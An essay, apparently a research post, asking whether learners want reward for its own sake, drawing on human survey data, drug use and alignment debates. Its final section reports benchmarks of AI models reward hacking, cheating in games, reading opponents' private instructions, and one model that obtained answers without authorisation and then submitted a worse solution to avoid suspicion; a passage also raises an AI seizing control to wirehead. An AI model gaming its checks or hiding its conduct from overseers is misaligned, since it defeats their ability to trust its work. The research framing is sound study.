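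Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with a pill that changes how a person feels without changing what they perceive. Only 29% of people accepted a short version of the machine, but 53% accepted the pill. People who take the pill keep their friends, job and home, so accepting it requires only a weak wireheading drive, in Steven Byrnes's sense.

Inglis (2021) described a machine that offers only pleasure, a constant high like heroin's, with no imaginary novels or friends. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university whether a future in which every sentient being was plugged into one would be good and worth trying to achieve, and 5.3% said yes. This question is the closest any of the surveys comes to wireheading, but it concerns everyone, and people might reject that future while wanting an hour a week in the machine themselves.

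About half of the people surveyed would give up reality for much more pleasure, at least when choosing for a stranger, and hardly any would choose Nozick's machine without the extra pleasure. Most people seem to want both pleasure and reality, and their choice depends on how much of one they must give up for the other. Even those who choose the machine may not want pleasure alone, since it also offers the experience of being loved.

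### A drug that feels like success

A hedonist can reply that people refuse the machine because of pleasure. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version as plausible, in which people refuse partly to escape the unpleasant thought of plugging in.

Byrnes explained in more detail how this might work in reply to a commenter. The commenter thought a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made them feel they had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It seemed puzzling that a creature that learns from reward could turn down so much reward.

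Byrnes began with what the brain finds rewarding from birth. That probably includes clearing up confusion and winning the admiration of people who matter to us. It doesn't include proving theorems, but the mathematician expects a proof to bring both insight and admiration. Byrnes therefore thinks they would take a pill that guaranteed them some other great insight and real admiration for it, but not a proof of the hypothesis. They would refuse a pill that only gave them a false memory of the proof, because it would bring neither insight nor admiration. They would also refuse a pill that supplied only the good feeling, because that would sound to them like cocaine.

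Byrnes's last offer is to tell the mathematician the solution in secret and let them take all the credit. The admiration would now be real, and some people would accept. Byrnes thinks many would not, because social rewards depend on what a person believes as well as on what other people do. Applause is less enjoyable for someone who knows they don't deserve it. The mathematician imagines that knowledge along with the applause, so the plan feels less good and they turn it down.

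This doesn't quite explain why the mathematician would refuse the false memory, since after taking that drug they would believe they deserved the applause. But they have to decide before taking it, and in Byrnes's account, people judge a plan by how good it seems now, given what they have already learned to value. They may also predict their future feelings, but they don't have to. The mathematician might become attached to the drug after taking it, as people do to cocaine, but understanding how it works doesn't create that attachment.

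The commenter gave a starker example of choosing between outcomes that feel the same to you afterwards. One button makes a rabbit disappear painlessly, another makes it disappear painfully, and both erase your memory of the choice. You can still prefer the painless one. Similarly, Rowland's participants chose real life for Boris, who would never know the difference.

It is harder to say what would count against Byrnes's account. Another participant in the discussion brought up a captured revolutionary who dies under torture to protect a secret, apparently giving up reward for a cause. Byrnes answered that feeling admired is also rewarding, and that the prisoner weighs it against the pain. If both talking and staying silent can count as following reward, the example can't test the theory.

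The guess about the bare good feeling is easier to check, and it doesn't fit well with Hindriks and Douven's survey, in which just over half of people accepted a pill of roughly that kind. The comparison with cocaine may explain much of the mismatch, because people know that cocaine is dangerous and that the imaginary pill is not. Nobody seems to have surveyed mathematicians about the false memory.

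### Paying to want food less

People make a real choice about the pleasure of food when they take semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, or a similar drug. After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which makes the stomach empty more slowly and acts on the brain to reduce hunger. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1 but lasts for days rather than minutes, so most users inject it once a week.

The drugs also seem to make food less tempting. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On semaglutide, they ate about 24% less when they could eat freely, had fewer cravings and showed less preference for fatty food. Liselotte van Bloemendaal and colleagues (2015) scanned volunteers' brains after giving them exenatide, an older drug of the same type. Reward areas responded less when the volunteers expected chocolate milk,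 but more when they drank it. In Berridge and colleagues' terms, the drug may have reduced wanting without reducing liking. The effect may not be limited to food. In a small trial by Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025), low doses of semaglutide reduced craving for alcohol in people with alcohol use disorder.

Use of these drugs has grown quickly in the United States. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) surveyed 5,065 adults in May and June 2026 and found that 15% had ever taken one for weight loss and 11% were currently doing so, up from 3% in 2024. YouGov's *Weight Loss Drugs* (2026) found a lower figure in August, when 10% had ever taken semaglutide to lose weight, but it asked about only that drug. Polls that include people who take the drugs for diabetes or other illnesses find slightly more current users. The health research organisation KFF (2025) found 12%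 in the autumn of 2025, and the survey firm PRC (2026) found 13.2%. Even YouGov's 10% is many times the share of adults who purge weekly.

Most users start for a medical reason. In KFF's poll, 38% of people who had ever taken one of the drugs did so mainly to treat a chronic condition such as diabetes or heart disease, 30% mainly to lose weight, and 32% for both reasons. The list price was about $1,000 a month. More than half of users found the drugs hard to afford, and 27% had health insurance but paid the whole cost themselves.

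About a third of the people who had ever used the drugs had stopped. Among everyone who had used them, 14% stopped because of the cost, 13% because of side effects and 5% because their condition improved. These reasons cover almost everyone who stopped, so probably few people quit because they missed enjoying their food, although some might have counted that as a side effect.

A person who wanted as much reward as possible from food would not take these drugs. Food is most rewarding to someone who is hungry, and the drugs reduce hunger. A sweetener removes calories but keeps the taste, whereas semaglutide makes people want less of both. Living longer would hardly make up for the loss. Suppose the pleasure of eating fell by a quarter, roughly in line with how much less people ate in Blundell's trial. Someone with 40 years left would then need

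40 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 53

years of meals to get the same total, or 13 extra years of life, which is far more than weight loss is likely to give most people.

But users may be exchanging reward from food for other rewards, such as better health, liking how they look and other people's approval. The Q-learning formula uses a single total, so a learner following it would take the drug if these other rewards were larger than the reward lost from food. This seems to me a correct account of what reward-seekers could do, so GLP-1 use is evidence only against the narrow idea that people maximise the reward they get from eating. It is unclear how much looks and approval matter to users, because the published poll results include no questions about them.

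Users may not be giving up much pleasure. Many describe relief from what they call "food noise", constant and unwelcome thoughts about eating. If a craving brings little enjoyment, even someone who cared only about pleasure would have good reason to get rid of it. The chocolate milk experiment also suggests that people might still enjoy what they do eat.

Most people with diabetes would surely refuse a pill that stopped them worrying about their blood sugar without lowering it. This wouldn't show that they value health beyond the pleasant feeling of being healthy, because someone who sought only pleasure would also refuse, to avoid the pain and blindness that untreated diabetes eventually causes. A cleaner test would be a pill that made people feel slim and admired without changing their appearance or their friends' opinions of them. Choosing semaglutide instead would suggest that they wanted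 more than the feeling, though, like the mathematician, they might refuse the pill because the false version felt worse to think about.

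## What the rates imply about whether learners want reward for its own sake

The ways people keep a pleasure without its biological purpose range from very common to almost unheard of. Appetite-reducing drugs are a useful comparison because people who take them give up some pleasure.

| Practice | Kind of loophole | How common | Main drawbacks | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Blocking | 54% of American women aged 15–49 in a given month | Side effects, effort, sometimes an operation | Having fewer children, or having them later |
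| Purging | Blocking | About 1% of South Australian adults weekly | Nausea, illness, shame | Fear of gaining weight |
| Chewing and spitting | Blocking | 0.4% of South Australian adults in three months | Shame, wasted food | Tasting forbidden food |
| Diet drinks | Substitution | About 20% of Americans | Weaker reward than sugar | Sweet taste with fewer calories |
| Masturbation | Substitution | 78% of British men and 40% of British women aged 16–44 in a month | Embarrassment | Sexual pleasure |
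| Alcohol | Direct stimulation | 44% of people aged 15 and over in a year | Hangovers, illness, addiction | Pleasure, relief, company |
| Drugs other than alcohol and tobacco | Direct stimulation | About 6% of people aged 15–64 in a year | Illness, addiction, arrest | Pleasure, relief, company |
| Pleasure electrodes | Direct stimulation | None on sale | Brain surgery, expense | Unknown |
| Appetite-reducing drugs | None | 11% of American adults currently, for weight loss | Expense, side effects | Health and weight loss |

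Drawbacks explain these differences in rates much better than the kind of loophole does. Contraception and purging both work by blocking a biological result of the pleasurable act, but contraception is common and purging is rare. Wine and brain electrodes both act directly on the reward mechanism, but only the electrodes require surgery.

Chewing food and spitting it out is easy and painless but still uncommon, because most people can get the same taste by eating the food and would gain nothing by spitting it out. A loophole attracts people when it offers something they can't easily get in the usual way and its drawbacks are small enough. That would be true whether people wanted only reward or wanted a slim figure or a small family, so the rates alone can't show what people ultimately want.

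### Three hypotheses about people

If people wanted only reward, they might look after their children devotedly, but only because doing so feels good. They would use any loophole that increased their lifetime reward. They would avoid heroin because it usually ends badly, but would happily take a drug that felt as good and didn't end badly. They wouldn't care whether a friend was real or a perfect imitation if they could never feel the difference.

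On a mixed hypothesis, people want reward and also other things for their own sake, such as the welfare of a particular child. They would accept pleasure if they had to give up little else for it, and refuse it if they had to give up too much of those other things.

Under a world-only hypothesis, people want things in the world, such as pizza, friends and children, and never care about how an experience feels for its own sake. They would use a loophole only to get or protect something else. A couple might use condoms to afford a house, but no patient would ask for an anaesthetic if the filling would be just as good without one.

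Contraception fits all three accounts. A couple who wanted only reward would like sex without the years of broken sleep that children bring, and a couple who cared only about the world could want each other and a house but not children. The rarity of purging and the absence of pleasure electrodes also fit all three, because hardly anyone has a reason to purge and surgery would be a bad choice for nearly everyone. The two practices people cite most often in this debate are therefore among the least useful for settling it.

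The world-only hypothesis does not easily explain some ordinary behaviour. Patients ask for anaesthetics. People choose diet cola over water, although neither feeds them. Someone who masturbates alone gets only the experience, and just over half of Hindriks and Douven's participants accepted a pill that would change only how they felt. Replying that the cola drinker wants cola, which is a thing in the world, would leave no behaviour that could count against the hypothesis, because even a person who wants an electrode switched on wants a thing in the world.

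The reward-only hypothesis also fails to explain other choices. When Rowland made the experience machine no more enjoyable than real life, 73 of 81 people still chose real life for a stranger. Many people also buy life insurance, paying now for a benefit they will never see. If they were buying only peace of mind, they should be equally satisfied with a cheaper pill that produced the same calm and left the family with nothing, but few parents would be. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made a similar point against the theory that all desires are for pleasure: it would be hard to take pleasure in a family's safety without already caring about the family.

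Butler's argument shows that a desire can begin with reward and still be for something else. A man may have grown fond of his dog because stroking it felt nice, but if someone offered him the feeling in exchange for the dog, he would probably keep the dog. The argument doesn't show that caring must come before reward, because a baby may find its mother's face rewarding before it cares about her.

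The mixed hypothesis therefore fits best, but the evidence for it comes mostly from survey answers and everyday examples, and little comes from the rates. It is also the easiest hypothesis to satisfy, because it covers everyone from people who care about almost nothing but pleasure to people who care about pleasure only a little.

### How reward could teach someone to want pizza

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the essay that contains the pizza test, offers an explanation for how people could learn from reward and still end up wanting other things.

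Suppose you go for pizza with friends after work, and the taste of a bite triggers reward. Your brain then works out which recent thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a step researchers call credit assignment, and makes them a little more likely in similar situations. Here, these were the thoughts that it would be fun to see your friends and that the pizza shop was nearby, and the decision to lift the slice to your mouth. None of them was about reward, so the meal makes you more inclined to seek pizza and friends, but not to seek reward.

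If you had been thinking that pizza would activate your reward circuitry, eating it would have strengthened that thought too, and after many such meals you might do more and more things for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but thinks it happens most easily to someone who already acts for the sake of reward. Even that person would have been thinking about where the shop was and what to order, so the meal would strengthen other motives as well.

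Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later discovers that pressing the button causes the reward. If the robot pressed it, it would become more likely to do so again, but that is a reason to press the button only if the robot already wants reward. Its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and if it wants a clean floor, pressing the button doesn't help.

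Turner argues that training doesn't favour robots that want reward over robots that want something that always goes along with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a particular object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours robots that seek red things just as much. A critic might object that training favours whatever gets the most reward, so it must favour robots that want reward. Turner answers that this argument would also imply that evolution produced creatures who want to spread their genes, which it did not.

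There is also a mathematical reason for expecting learners to pursue reward. Under certain conditions, researchers can prove that methods like Q-learning end up choosing whatever brings the most reward in the long run. Suppose γ, the factor that makes later rewards count for less, is 0.99, and that ordinary life brings a reward of 1 at every step. Staying at home for ever is then worth

1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

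Suppose also that a drug on the other side of the world, 30 steps away, brings a single reward of 1,000. Travelling to take it is worth at least

1,000 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 740

so the learner sets off. Turner uses an example like this to show that the proof can't apply to people, since it would turn everyone into a drug addict. The proof assumes that the learner tries every action in every situation many times. Anyone who did that would soon be dead, and real people never try most of what they could do.

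One reader pointed out that some people travel abroad for drugs. This shows that a person can learn about a distant reward and pursue it, but the proof holds only if everyone does.

### Keeping temptation out of reach

Turner's account also explains why a person who knows about wireheading might refuse it. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that a perfect pleasure device would leave them caring mainly about the device, and that the dogs would then go unfed. They refuse because of the values they have now, even though they know they would be very happy afterwards.

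Steven Byrnes described in more detail how such values could survive. In a learner's first few experiences, reward and the task nearly always come together, so the learner might come to want the task, the reward or both. If it mainly comes to want the task, and can by then understand its own situation, it can avoid cases where the two would separate, because they would change what it wants. Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs for this reason.

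A reader noticed that this account seemed to conflict with an influential earlier paper on AI. Imagine a creature that likes raspberries but knows that blueberries would give it more reward. Byrnes seemed to predict that it would avoid blueberries, while the paper seemed to predict that it would eat them to protect its love of raspberries. Byrnes answered that both could be right, because the predictions apply to creatures that learn in different ways. If a creature learns from moment to moment, as a brain does, eating blueberries strengthens its taste for them, so it avoids them to keep its love of raspberries. If a process like evolution instead keeps or discards whole creatures according to their total reward, a raspberry lover does best to eat the blueberries, so that it survives and has descendants that love raspberries too.

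Another alignment researcher, Leo Gao, described people as a contest between a clever planner and a rather stupid reward system. The planner can predict that electrodes would bring enormous reward, but the reward system can't react to them until they are switched on. The planner can therefore win by avoiding such rewards, and addiction happens when it fails to see the danger in time. Gao also warned that a smarter reward system might overcome this protection by doing a little planning itself and gently steering a person toward something addictive, somewhat as casinos and snack companies already do from outside.

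Many of the veterans who avoided heroin after Vietnam gave fear of addiction as a reason, which fits the idea that people don't want reward for its own sake. But the same fear would keep a prudent reward-seeker away from the drug. To tell the two motives apart, we would have to offer people a drug that was permanently pleasant and harmless but made them indifferent to everything else. Byrnes suggests a harsher choice, in which you would be in perpetual bliss while your friends and family were tortured. Many people would refuse, and it would be hard to explain their refusal as prudence.

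People also seem to have some protection besides avoidance, since most Americans who had tried cocaine had not become dependent on it. One or two doses may be too few to cause dependence, or work, friends and children may keep providing other rewards. In either case, values look less fragile than Gao's account suggests, at least against drugs that people can stop taking.

### Tasty food as everyday wireheading

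Several readers thought Turner had overlooked how much ordinary life already resembles wireheading. Their main example was delicious food, because it is legal, respectable and sought by people everywhere. The reader who raised it also thought an AI might press its reward button for similar reasons, if pressing it was easy and didn't interfere with taking out the rubbish. Turner agreed reward might well become a secondary goal, but doubted it would be the main one. Another reader called obesity the first real-life example of wireheading and concluded that Turner was too optimistic.

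Obesity is weaker evidence than it seems that people want reward for its own sake. A burger still feeds the person who eats it, and people also eat because they are hungry, busy or with friends. Many people with obesity want to eat less and will pay for semaglutide to help. Overeating does show that a reward can repeatedly override a person's other aims, but it doesn't show that people want reward above all else.

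Byrnes makes a broader version of the objection when discussing how future AI systems might behave. Someone studying humans 100,000 years ago would hardly have predicted ice cream, video games, television, puppies kept as pets or fentanyl, all of which strongly trigger innate rewards. In Byrnes's view, people arrived at these by searching through an enormous number of possible things to make and keeping those that felt good, not by an old habit accidentally misfiring.

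This is a useful correction to arguments based on what individuals choose. People may never set out to maximise reward, but their society can still gradually fill with things that trigger it, because people keep buying them. Yet the list also includes puppies, whose owners clean up after them and pay vets to keep them alive. This suggests that the owners want more than a pleasant feeling.

The wish for status may also have originated in evolved rewards. But someone who writes thoughtful comments on the internet wouldn't necessarily be content to feel admired if no one read them, any more than the man with the dog would be content with the feeling of stroking it if there were no dog.

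### How much of the brain is reward learning

Paul Christiano raised a different objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed about what people want. Turner treats people as examples of what reinforcement learning produces, but human brains do much besides reinforcement learning, and those other processes may be why people care about the world. Christiano thought people's fear of death and hopes for their children fit badly with the theory that every desire is learned from an inborn reward.

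Byrnes replied that this objection relied too heavily on the word "purely". A reinforcement learning program also has other parts, such as one that learns to predict the world without any reward, and people still call it a reinforcement learning agent. Byrnes thinks the brain is broadly similar. The genome fixes some functions directly, such as the control of heart rate, since a baby that had to learn this by trial and error would die. But Byrnes expects the reward that people are born with to strongly influence what they come to want, while admitting that this is a conjecture many psychologists would reject.

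Their disagreement matters because it bears on whether people are a fair sample of reward learners. If love for children depends on a special mechanism that evolved, an AI trained by reward would lack it, and we could learn nothing from parents' love about what the AI would want. If that love grows out of ordinary reward learning, an AI could develop something similar. We can't use statistics on contraception or sweeteners to choose between these explanations, because both predict that parents love their children.

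Christiano said that people care about reward more than he would have guessed from the amount of reinforcement learning they can do in a lifetime, and he suspected that other systems in the brain help shape how they feel about pleasure. Those systems could have increased people's interest in pleasure as well as in other things, so his view doesn't simply imply that people are less driven by reward than machines would be.

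He also doubted that a learner could keep caring only about the task if the actions that earned reward often differed from those that served the task. An AI that learns from human ratings can almost always get slightly higher ratings by predicting what the raters will like than by working out what is good. Over many rounds of training, these small advantages should favour an AI that aims at the ratings. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as a built-in preference for simpler solutions, could outweigh a small advantage.

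People face many such cases, where they get a reward without the achievement that normally earns it. A student gets praise for an essay that a friend wrote, and a comedian gets laughs with a stolen joke. Christiano's argument implies that such experiences should teach people to seek praise and laughter for their own sake, and to some extent they do. Most people still prefer deserved praise, perhaps because knowing they cheated makes the praise less rewarding, as Byrnes suggested about the mathematician.

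### Learners that can plan

Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* in September 2023 saying that it concerned "model-free policy gradient" methods. These methods make an action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it, without using a model of the world to predict the action's effects. This limited scope is a problem for the human examples, because people do predict the consequences of their actions. Turner expects to reach similar conclusions about learners that plan, but accepts that some planners would pursue reward, including AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose whatever it predicts will bring the most reward.

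Tomasik describes how an animal might plan. A hungry animal sees another digging in the snow, guesses that there is food nearby and goes out into the cold, even though the cold is unpleasant. It may never have found food this way before, so no past reward has strengthened the habit. It goes because it expects a reward. Such an animal may also feel relief from believing that it is safe, before anything in its body has changed.

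Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks this possibility defeats Turner's argument for the learners that matter. In Gwern's view, humans and language models both plan with a model of the world, and such learners aim at reward if they know enough. Gwern considers the class of learners Turner described narrow and largely obsolete, and calls the essay harmful because readers keep applying it to all other learners.

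Gwern's best example uses two slot machine levers, of which the left pays much better. A simple neural network that receives no information learns to pull the left lever. If someone stops its training and then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. It has learned an action that used to bring reward, as Turner would expect.

Now suppose the network can remember its recent pulls and payouts, and the levers swap many times during training. If they swap again after training, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes to the right one. Its connections no longer change, so the reward isn't strengthening anything. The network is using the missing payouts as evidence that the levers have swapped.

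It may take about five failures to change its choice. Say the better lever pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. A pull that pays nothing is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the odds that they had just swapped were 1 to 500 beforehand, after four failures in a row they are

4⁴ : 500 = 256 : 500

or about 1 to 2, and after the fifth they are 1,024 to 500, or about 2 to 1. The network should change levers at that point.

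The same training method produced both networks, so Turner's restriction to model-free methods is less secure than it seems. A method that doesn't plan can train a network that does. Gwern compares this to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can.

But the example doesn't show that the second network wants reward for its own sake. A gambler who wanted money to pay for a child's school fees would change levers at the same moment. Turner's pizza test doesn't apply here, because pulling levers involves no task apart from getting the payout. Gwern has shown that learners can come to track reward and adjust to it quickly. Testing whether they would give up everything else for it requires a situation that offers something besides reward.

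Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine and human decisions, agrees with Gwern about capable learners and thinks people often look different because they pursue reward badly. Someone considering the experience machine imagines a few vivid outcomes and roughly averages how good each one seems. The thought of a weeping family is so vivid that it outweighs years of imagined bliss. Herd expects people who are better at thinking to pursue reward more strictly, because they would add up the rewards more accurately.

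Herd argues that people who give great weight to their family's grief when considering the experience machine are making a mistake in adding up reward. If so, thinking about the machine more should probably make people more willing to enter it. Philosophers have thought about it much more than the New Zealand students, but only 13% of them would enter, compared with 16% of the students. This is only slight evidence against Herd, because the questions differed and skill at philosophy may not be skill at getting reward. The bigger difficulty is that someone who cares about their family would also give the family's grief great weight, which is only a mistake if reward was what the person wanted.

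Turner changed position on one important point in 2025, adding that the original essay had not allowed for pretraining, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before it receives any reward. That writing often discusses rewards, grades and how to earn them. A pretrained model can therefore think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training on human ratings may well strengthen such thoughts. The robot with the rubbish had no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions early signs of motives like these in AI systems, but warns that other motives close to reward-seeking may be just as plausible.

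The alignment researcher Richard Ngo had argued the other side. Reward is abstract, and an AI usually doesn't observe it while working, so Ngo expects the AI to learn more visible goals first. People feel pleasure and pain directly, so they care about those and hardly at all about the wiring of their reward centres. Christiano replied that developers often train part of an AI system to predict reward, which makes reward fairly familiar to the system. If Ngo is right, people should want reward more than AI systems do, because people can feel something close to it. But AI systems could want it more if pretraining matters as much as Turner now thinks.

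### How far the human example should change anyone's mind

Turner and Christiano eventually put numbers on their disagreement about how much we can infer about other learners from the fact that people care about the world. Christiano called this fact "incredibly weak evidence", because selection would probably have made people care about the world regardless of what reinforcement learning usually does.

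Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Take two hypotheses about learners in general: that they usually want reward, or that they mostly want other things. The evidence is that people care about the world, which means that the reward-only hypothesis is false of them. The odds in favour of "mostly other things" then grow by a factor of

P(people care about the world, if learners mostly want other things) ÷ P(people care about the world, if learners usually want reward)

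The top of this fraction can't exceed 1, so the fraction can't exceed 1 divided by the bottom. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that people would care about the world even if learners usually want reward. Then the evidence can multiply the odds by at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Turner estimated this probability at about 0.2, comparing it to the surprise of getting heads on two coin flips in a row. With that estimate, the limit rises to 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

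| Chance that people would care about the world if learners usually want reward | Largest factor | From 50%, belief that learners mostly want other things rises to | From 20%, it rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Christiano's example) | 1.25 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.2 (Turner's estimate) | 5 | 83% | 56% |

Christiano's comment seems to contain a slip. He gave 80% as the chance that people would care about the world if learners *don't* usually want reward, and he also inverted the fraction. Taken literally, these do give a maximum of 1.25, but that maximum limits how far the evidence could favour reward-wanting, not how far it could favour Turner's hypothesis. If the chance were 0.8 on Turner's hypothesis and 0.1 on the other, the evidence would multiply the odds in Turner's favour by 8. Christiano almost certainly meant 80% to be the chance if learners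 do usually want reward, because he had just said that people would be fairly likely to care about the world even in that case.

Which view is closer to the truth depends on how strongly selection acted against people who wanted only reward. The list of loopholes supports Turner's view that an ancestor who cared only about good feelings might have left as many children as anyone else. Reliable contraception, sweeteners, purified drugs and electrodes are all recent, and masturbation, which is ancient, probably prevented few births. So for most of human history, selection had little chance to favor people who wanted things such as food over people who wanted only the pleasure those things gave.

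Another participant asked Turner whether someone who cared only about feelings would die to save a child when doing so would help their genes spread. Turner thought probably not, and called this a good counterpoint. The person might have learned that heroism brings status and that status feels good, but Turner admitted that such explanations were becoming contorted. Turner counted the point as perhaps one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds. Applied to the estimate of 0.2, that would change the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, raising the probability to one in three and lowering the limit from 5 to 3.

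Selection could also have solved the problem without making anyone care about the world, by making babies more rewarding or the sight of a child in danger unbearable. So a figure of about 0.5 seems easier to defend than 0.2 or 0.8, and it raises the belief from even odds to 67% at most. Christiano thought the human example should change the odds for neural networks by less than 10%, because they differ from brains in so many ways. That would raise even odds to about 52% at most.

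More surveys of human behaviour would do little to raise these figures. They could make us surer that people care about the world, but hardly anyone in this debate doubts that. People also share one basic design of brain, so eight billion people don't count as eight billion separate tests. Evidence from a second kind of learner, built differently and not shaped by natural selection, would add much more.

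The calculation also leaves out the other half of the mixed hypothesis. People care about the world, but nearly all of them care about pleasure too, so the best-known example of a creature that learns from reward wants a good deal of pleasure for its own sake. Turner accepts this, and describes people as usually having at least a weak motive of this kind. A weak motive can still decide what someone does when acting on it takes little effort or sacrifice, which is why diet cola sells so well. The same might be true of an AI system that could easily change its own reward.

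A low rate among people is not very comforting. The reader who mentioned drug tourism noted that society can cope with a small percentage of addicts, but that no powerful AI system can be allowed to seize control in order to wirehead. A system that ignored its reward wouldn't necessarily be safe either. As the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said in a discussion with Byrnes, a rocket that misses the Moon because of faulty navigation isn't likely to land on Mars instead.

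## The same question measured in AI systems

AI systems can provide evidence from a second kind of learner, although language models are not wholly independent of us because they learn from human writing. Researchers can also run experiments on a model that they can't run on a person. For example, they can copy it and give the two copies different beliefs. But most measurements so far are base rates, like those from surveys of people. They show how often models reward hack, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing the intended task.

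### How often models take a loophole

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer jobs, such as cleaning data and tracing faults in logs. Every job had an honest solution, but a model could also cut corners, for example by copying an answer it came across or making up a result. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on building statistical models from data with a planted shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on text games, some against an opponent, with planted ways to cheat that a program could detect.

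| Setting | What counted | Lowest model | Highest model | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer jobs | Any shortcut during a step or chain of steps | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 4.6% (calculated) | Thaman |
| Text games | Any cheating in a series of three games | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 17.2% | Roth and colleagues |
| Statistical modelling | A final submission that two AI judges assessed as a hack | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 57.1% | Prasad and colleagues |

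Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut in Thaman's standard jobs, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, took one in three-quarters of its BaitBench runs. This difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models.

BaitBench told the agents to raise their score on a public test, and the shortcut did that. In one task, the data came from sources such as individual users, and the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could do very well on the public test by averaging each source's past values, but this was useless for the hidden test, in which every source was new. The same method would be sensible for a company that wanted forecasts about its existing customers. In half the runs, nobody warned the agents against such methods, so some of the 57.1% may be agents doing what they were asked.

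Misunderstanding can't explain all of the hacking, however. For six of the seven agents, another AI judge found that at least 88% of the hacked runs showed signs that the agent had recognised the problem. When the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts, the average hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the warning.

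In Thaman's jobs, the shortcuts were harder to mistake for legitimate work, and the honest work was usually manageable. Convenience affected the models much as it does people. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, every model took them more often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Closing off the easy shortcuts removed about 88% of the hacking, and the models completed nearly as many jobs as before.

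As in human surveys, the rate also depends on which cases are counted. Kimi K2.5 has the lowest rate in BaitBench partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among the runs with recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%. A model's rate for one kind of cheating is also a poor guide to its rate for another. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never looked up a hidden solution, but it exploited a planted programming error in 28% of its series. GLM-5.1 looked up the solution in 10% of its series and read its opponent's private instructions in 60%.

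*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reported a test in which cheating could not succeed. Gui removed the known solutions and cut off the internet, then had nine coding models each try 20 difficult repairs to large programs such as Linux. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model still looked for a finished answer instead of working one out. Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria for this only once, in a way that Gui considered ordinary engineering. Gui did not report what share of runs included such a search, so these results can't go in the table.

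Gui calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut" and thinks the models picked it up in training environments where the answers had leaked. This is plausible, because a search that used to work could easily continue where it no longer does. But Gui tested finished models, so the study can't confirm where the behaviour came from.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models gives some evidence that reinforcement learning causes the hacking. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's hacking rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

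### Cheating without wanting reward

A model can hack its reward without representing reward at all. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished the race. It didn't need to represent points as something to pursue, because reward had simply strengthened the movements that came before it, as Turner's account predicts. A language model could have an equally narrow habit of skipping difficult tests.

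A model might also take a shortcut to make the tests pass, to please the user, or because it misjudges what the user would accept. Where Thaman could read a model's written reasoning, 72% of the hacks came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was an efficient way to do the job. Those explanations may be wrong, just as the cocaine users who pressed a button for a dose they couldn't feel misdescribed what they were doing.

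Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" because a model that had cheated in one game of Wordle almost always cheated again in later ones. But the models had access to the earlier games, which showed that the trick worked. Repeating a trick that worked isn't necessarily addiction, since a commuter who discovers a quicker route will also use it the next day.

The same researchers told models that they would be rewarded for winning, or replaced if they lost. These messages made little difference to cheating, and Claude and Gemini cheated less. If models were cheating to get reward, the messages might have increased cheating. The result is only weak evidence against reward-seeking, because a promise in a prompt is not the reward used in training, and the models may not have believed it.

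A low rate of cheating is equally hard to interpret, because a model that wanted reward and expected someone to check its work would avoid obvious cheating, just as a prudent person who wanted only pleasure would avoid heroin. Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

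### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too, as it should if the model aims at reward rather than following a fixed habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports such an experiment by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

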